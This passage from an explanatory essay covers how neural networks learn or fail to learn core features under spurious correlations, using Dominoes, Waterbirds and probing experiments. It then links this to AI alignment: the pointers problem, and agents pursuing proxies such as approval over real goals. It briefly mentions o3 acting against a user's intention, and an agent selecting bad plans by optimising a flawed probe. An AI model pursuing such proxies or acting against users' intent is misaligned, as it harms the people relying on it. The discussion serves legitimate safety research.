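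When a few exceptions in the training data lowered the correlation to 99%, the probe identified the lower half almost as well as a network trained on the lower halves alone, even for cars and trucks. The network therefore failed to learn the core feature only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn than the digit.

### The pull of a few exceptions

A calculation by Qiu and colleagues helps explain why a few exceptions matter so much. Suppose a network has so far learned only the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. Its best prediction gives probability $\lambda$ to the label that feature suggests.

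Training then changes the weights in proportion to the error that remains. This error is $1-\lambda$ on the examples where the spurious feature is right and $\lambda$ on those where it is wrong. Weighting each error by its share of the examples gives the total pull towards the core feature:

$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without a spurious feature, the network would start by giving each label a probability of 1/2, and the pull would be 1/2. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the pull by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This factor is 0.19 at a correlation of 95%, about 0.04 at 99% and 0 at 100%. The exceptions supply half of any remaining pull, however rare they are.

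At 99%, learning is slow but can still succeed with enough training, while at 100% it stops once the network's predictions reach full confidence. Real networks sometimes start learning one feature before they finish learning another, which may be how the Dominoes network learned something about 7s and 9s. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of training, the network learns the spurious feature faster early on if that feature is simple enough. Qiu and colleagues found that in some of their artificial data the network learned both features at the same time. They also note that neurons devoted to the spurious feature use up part of the network's capacity, so a small network may never learn the core feature.

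### A car that only had to be a vehicle

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) presents a version of Dominoes that shows which part of a concept a network fails to learn. The network had to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, while trucks and dogs appeared with a different digit. In the test, any digit could appear with any picture.

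The digit alone doesn't determine the label here, so the network had to learn something from the photographs, but only enough to tell vehicles from animals. If the digit is a 1 and the picture shows a vehicle, the answer is "automobile". When Du paired the digit 1 with pictures of dogs, the network answered "cat" 99% of the time.

Du then retrained the last layer on data in which the digits were no longer informative:

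| Network | Accuracy on the four classes | Accuracy on vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| The same network with a new last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on the photographs without digits | 87.75% | 98.30% |

We would expect the starting score from a network that knows the digit and the broad category, since the digit is misleading in half of the test pictures. Retraining closed about half of the gap with the network trained without digits. When it got the broad category right, the retrained network chose correctly between the two vehicles or the two animals about 70% of the time ($68.12/97.55$), compared with about 89% for the network trained without digits and 50% for guessing.

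So the network learned "vehicle" almost perfectly and "automobile" only weakly. Du suggests that the finer information was lost in the middle layers. The experiment has no control like the one Kirichenko and colleagues used, so some of the 70% may come from features that would have been there anyway. Du also warns that such a clean hierarchy may be hard to find outside synthetic data.

### Features that training suppresses

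Training can also make a useful feature harder to decode than it was before. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures that varied in shape, colour and texture, and fitted probes to networks before and after training. Even with random weights, untrained networks preserve a good deal of information about the picture. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network.

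When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour much better than shape. In two of its layers, shape was less decodable than before training. When the two predictive features were shape and texture instead, the network favoured shape. In both cases, it favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training.

In another experiment, the inputs were strings of zeros and ones. A hard feature, which required combining several entries, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on an easy feature, which a single linear layer could compute, even when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time. A probe could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and more powerful, non-linear probes did little better.

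A probe could, however, recover an individual entry with about 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to was of no use for the task. The representation still held much of the information needed to compute the hard feature, but the network hadn't combined it. A new linear readout can't combine it either, so the feature had not been learned.

These networks trained on only 256 examples, and Qiu and colleagues' more optimistic results suggest that more data could have helped. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that researchers can construct such cases, but argue that networks learn the core feature well in many practical ones.

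### Noisy labels

The standard benchmarks may be easier than practical problems in one important respect. In Waterbirds, the kind of bird always determines the label by design, while the background is misleading 5% of the time. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied the case where wrong labels make the core feature less reliable than the spurious one. They found that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if it is less noisy than the spurious feature.

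Their theory uses a two-layer linear network. Let $\eta_{\text{core}}$ be the standard deviation of the part of the label that the core feature can't explain, and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ the standard deviation of the noise in the spurious feature. To reduce the training error as far as possible, the network gives the core feature the following share of the weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

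The core feature's share is 0.8 if it has half as much noise as the spurious one, and 0.2 if it has twice as much. The network compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers that mix the two features in roughly this proportion. When the share is 0.2, a new readout can multiply a number by five to bring the core feature back to full strength, but this also multiplies the unwanted part by five.

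To test this on photographs, Ye and colleagues deliberately changed some Waterbirds labels and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They retrained the last layer each time and measured worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. The spurious noise stayed at 5%:

| Core noise | Ordinary training | Pretrained features only | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
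| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

With clean labels, training on Waterbirds slightly improved the features from ImageNet. When the core noise exceeded the spurious noise, training made them worse. On Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12, depending on the two noise levels. On CelebA, training still helped a little at 10% core noise, so the point at which training becomes harmful varies between datasets.

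The method in the last column keeps a compressed version of the pretrained features fixed and trains the other features as usual. In this experiment, a quarter of the final features were fixed. Keeping these features fixed protects them from the noisy labels but also prevents them from improving.

### Birds that came from elsewhere

Pretraining can make a feature available for a repair even if the network could never have learned it from the data that caused the fault. Like the car-and-truck network, the Waterbirds network trained with a perfect correlation saw no exceptions, but it could still classify birds without their backgrounds. It had bird features from ImageNet to build on, while the car-and-truck network began with random weights.

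### Lost in an average

A feature may also be present in the middle of a network but get mixed with other features before the last layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) found this in the kind of image network that most of these experiments use. Near the end of such a network, each channel is a grid of numbers whose positions correspond to positions in the image. The network averages each grid and passes only the averages to the readout.

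On Dominoes, a single channel often responded to both the digit at the top and the photograph at the bottom. The two responses were in different parts of the grid, but averaging over the grid combined them into one number. A new last layer can only change the weight on this number, so it can't keep the response to the photograph and discard the response to the digit.

To measure how much a network relied on each half, Chew and Wang replaced one half of the picture with the corresponding half of another and recorded how much the output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ and $E_{\text{spu}}$ are the changes from replacing the core and spurious halves, the reliance on the core feature is the average of

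$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}$$

Reliance on the core feature was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% with a new last layer. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it only to 85.7%. Chew and Wang instead replaced the plain average over positions with a weighted one, using an attention mechanism that learns from balanced data which positions matter in each picture. This raised reliance on the core feature to 95.2%, about the same as in a network trained without the spurious correlation.

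Accuracy rose less. On pictures with a misleading digit, it was 75.6% with a new last layer and 79.0% with the new average. Even a readout that attends to the correct half of the picture depends on how well the earlier layers represent what is there. The method also made no difference on coloured digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels.

### Telling unused from unlearned

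An accurate probe is thus weaker evidence than it seems, and a feature may be present even when a probe for it is inaccurate. A feature's prominence in the representation can be just as misleading. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the representation. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature.

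A probe's score needs a baseline, and using several gives a better diagnosis because each rules out a different explanation. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature was at least 98% decodable from an untrained network, so a score of 98% after training would not be evidence of learning. Comparison with a network that has only been pretrained shows what training on the task added or removed, as in the Waterbirds table above. Comparison with a network trained only on the shortcut shows whether the probe would score just as well on features learned for another purpose.

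The number of examples the probe needs also helps show whether the network learned the feature. A linear probe on a ResNet-50 has so many weights that it can usually fit 500 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples counts. If that accuracy is already high with a hundred examples, the network had already learned most of what the probe needs. If the probe needs a hundred thousand, it may be learning the feature from those examples. There is no agreed number that separates the two cases, and Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty in deciding how much tuning counts as quick.

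Finally, we should test the probe on a change that its training data did not include. Group-balanced data breaks only the correlations that someone thought to balance. A probe fitted to balanced Waterbirds pictures could still rely on the bird's size, and we would find out only by testing it on small waterbirds and large landbirds. Hermann and Lampinen included a check of this kind in their picture experiments. For example, after training networks to recognise colours, they tested them on shapes that had not appeared in training.

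The results point to different repairs:

| What the probe finds | Likely state of the feature | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It beats the comparison networks with few examples and survives a new shift | Learned but underused | A new readout |
| It fails at the last layer but works at an earlier one | Learned, then mixed with something else | Retrain from the earlier layer onwards |
| It does worse than on the pretrained network | Damaged by training on the task | Go back to the pretrained features |
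| It does no better than on an untrained network, and not well | Not learned | New training on data that requires the feature |
| It works until something else changes | A near substitute | Data that separates the two, and possibly new training |

### Goals that never had to be separate

The coin in CoinRun was as closely tied to the end wall as the digits were to the cars and trucks, so training gave the agent no reason to represent the coin separately from the wall. The formula for how strongly exceptions to the correlation affect training applies to classifiers and doesn't carry over exactly to rewards, but a perfect correlation has the same consequence in both cases. Once the agent earns all the available reward by pursuing the proxy, it can't earn more by learning the intended goal.

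Even if training never taught the agent about coins, the coin might be distinctive enough to decode from the agent's network. That would be enough for a repair, as long as a new policy could use the information. We can't expect this for an abstract goal, just as we wouldn't expect to find "honest" or "what the user wants" in a network with random weights.

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's internal search, calls a general version of this difficulty the pointers problem. People's values are mostly about things in their own models of the world that they don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. For an AI to care about the friend's happiness rather than smiles or reassuring messages, its model of the world must contain something that corresponds to happiness, and we must be able to identify it. But an AI could predict its observations very well using concepts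 that don't match ours.

Our own concepts may also be faulty. A medieval doctor might have wanted an assistant to keep a patient's four humours in balance. An assistant with modern medical knowledge would have no concept of humours to aim at, except as something medieval doctors believed in. The doctor really cared about the patient's health, but someone would have to infer that, because it isn't in the instruction.

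The intended concept can therefore be absent from an AI, like the humours, or blurred, because training sharpens a concept only as far as the task requires. Du's network had a good concept of a vehicle but a poor one of an automobile, so a developer who tried to point it at automobiles would have pointed it at something in between. If such a system keeps learning, a blurred concept can sharpen in more than one way, and the original pointer doesn't determine which result the developer meant.

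The concept may also exist only as a prediction of what people would approve of. The agents discussed above that predict their evaluators' judgements could have only this kind of concept. The result on noisy labels adds to this worry, because people's ratings of an AI's answers agree almost perfectly with what looks good to them and less well with what is good. The intended feature is then noisier than the proxy, as it was when training damaged the bird features. Ye and colleagues studied image networks and a small linear model, and a large language model has room for many more features, so it is only a guess that training on human ratings would have the same effect.

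### The case for shared concepts

The main reply to this worry is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that different minds arrive at similar concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that understands people well will have concepts close to ours even if no one teaches it those concepts. Wentworth's retargeting plan also relies on this hypothesis.

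The small experiments give this idea only a little support. Hermann and Lampinen trained pairs of networks on the same task from different random starting weights, then measured how closely they agreed about which pictures were alike, with 1 as perfect agreement. Pairs trained to recognise shapes scored 0.624, and pairs trained on the harder task of recognising textures scored 0.408. Even untrained pairs scored 0.619. In the experiments with zeros and ones, networks that used the easy feature were also much more alike than networks that had to find the hard one. So training on the same task doesn't guarantee similar representations, and agreement is weakest for difficult features, which human values presumably are. But each of these networks learned one narrow task, and training may push a concept that is useful for thousands of tasks much more strongly towards a common form.

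Broad training on human text makes the case stronger. Beren Millidge argues that language models pick up human values from human text during pretraining, and ImageNet shows on a small scale that pretraining can supply what a later task leaves out. Text also contains many of the exceptions that a narrow task lacks, such as treatments that doctors praised and later found to be harmful, successful frauds, and friends who said they were fine when they weren't. To predict such text, a model has to distinguish what people approved of from what was good for them. Even if the two went together 99% of the time, the remaining pull toward learning the difference would be 4% of its full strength, which could be enough over a very large amount of text.

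Language models' behaviour fits this account. o3 recognised that its plan went against the user's intention, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in models that had learned to write insecure code. Both results would be hard to explain if the models had no concept of what people want.

This evidence comes from cases that people can judge. A model can learn the difference between approval and value from text only where someone eventually noticed the difference and wrote about it. It might have an accurate concept of a harmful medicine but no such concept for a plan whose harm no person would detect. It might extend the concept to such plans as we would want, or it might instead extend a similar concept that has matched it in every case so far. Another reason for caution is that features such as lying were weak in the small model discussed earlier, though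 they were stronger in a larger one.

### Learning the concept afterwards

If the model never learned the concept, the developer needs to train it to do so, which usually takes far more data than fitting a new readout. A few hundred pictures were enough to reweight the bird features learned from ImageNet, but the whole Waterbirds training set was too small to teach those features well from scratch.

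The new training also has to include situations where the intended concept makes a difference, preferably before the system comes to rely on the proxy. Developers can preserve features the system has already learned, as freezing some pretrained features did for Waterbirds. Chew and Wang found that a training method designed to produce better features improved results for both kinds of readout.

New training lacks one advantage of deep feature reweighting, which keeps the representation fixed. When the earlier layers change, an agent's skills and other goals may change too. The developer then has to test the whole system again, since the new training can introduce new shortcuts.

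It may also be hard to notice that new training is needed. A probe is fitted to its examples using whatever features the representation already has, so it may score very well even when the intended concept is missing, provided there is a close substitute. Suppose we want a probe for good plans, but the representation contains only a feature for plans that look good to people. If that feature gives the wrong answer on 1% of plans, the probe can still be 99% accurate on a random sample.

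This may be acceptable if the probe only has to sort plans from another source, but it is much less so if an agent uses the probe to choose its own plans. Suppose the 1% are bad plans that the probe scores above all the good ones, and the agent generates 100 plans independently and carries out the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 100 is such a bad plan is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and the agent will then carry out a bad plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is over 99.99%. The probe's average accuracy therefore becomes a worse guide to the plan the agent will carry out as the agent considers more plans.
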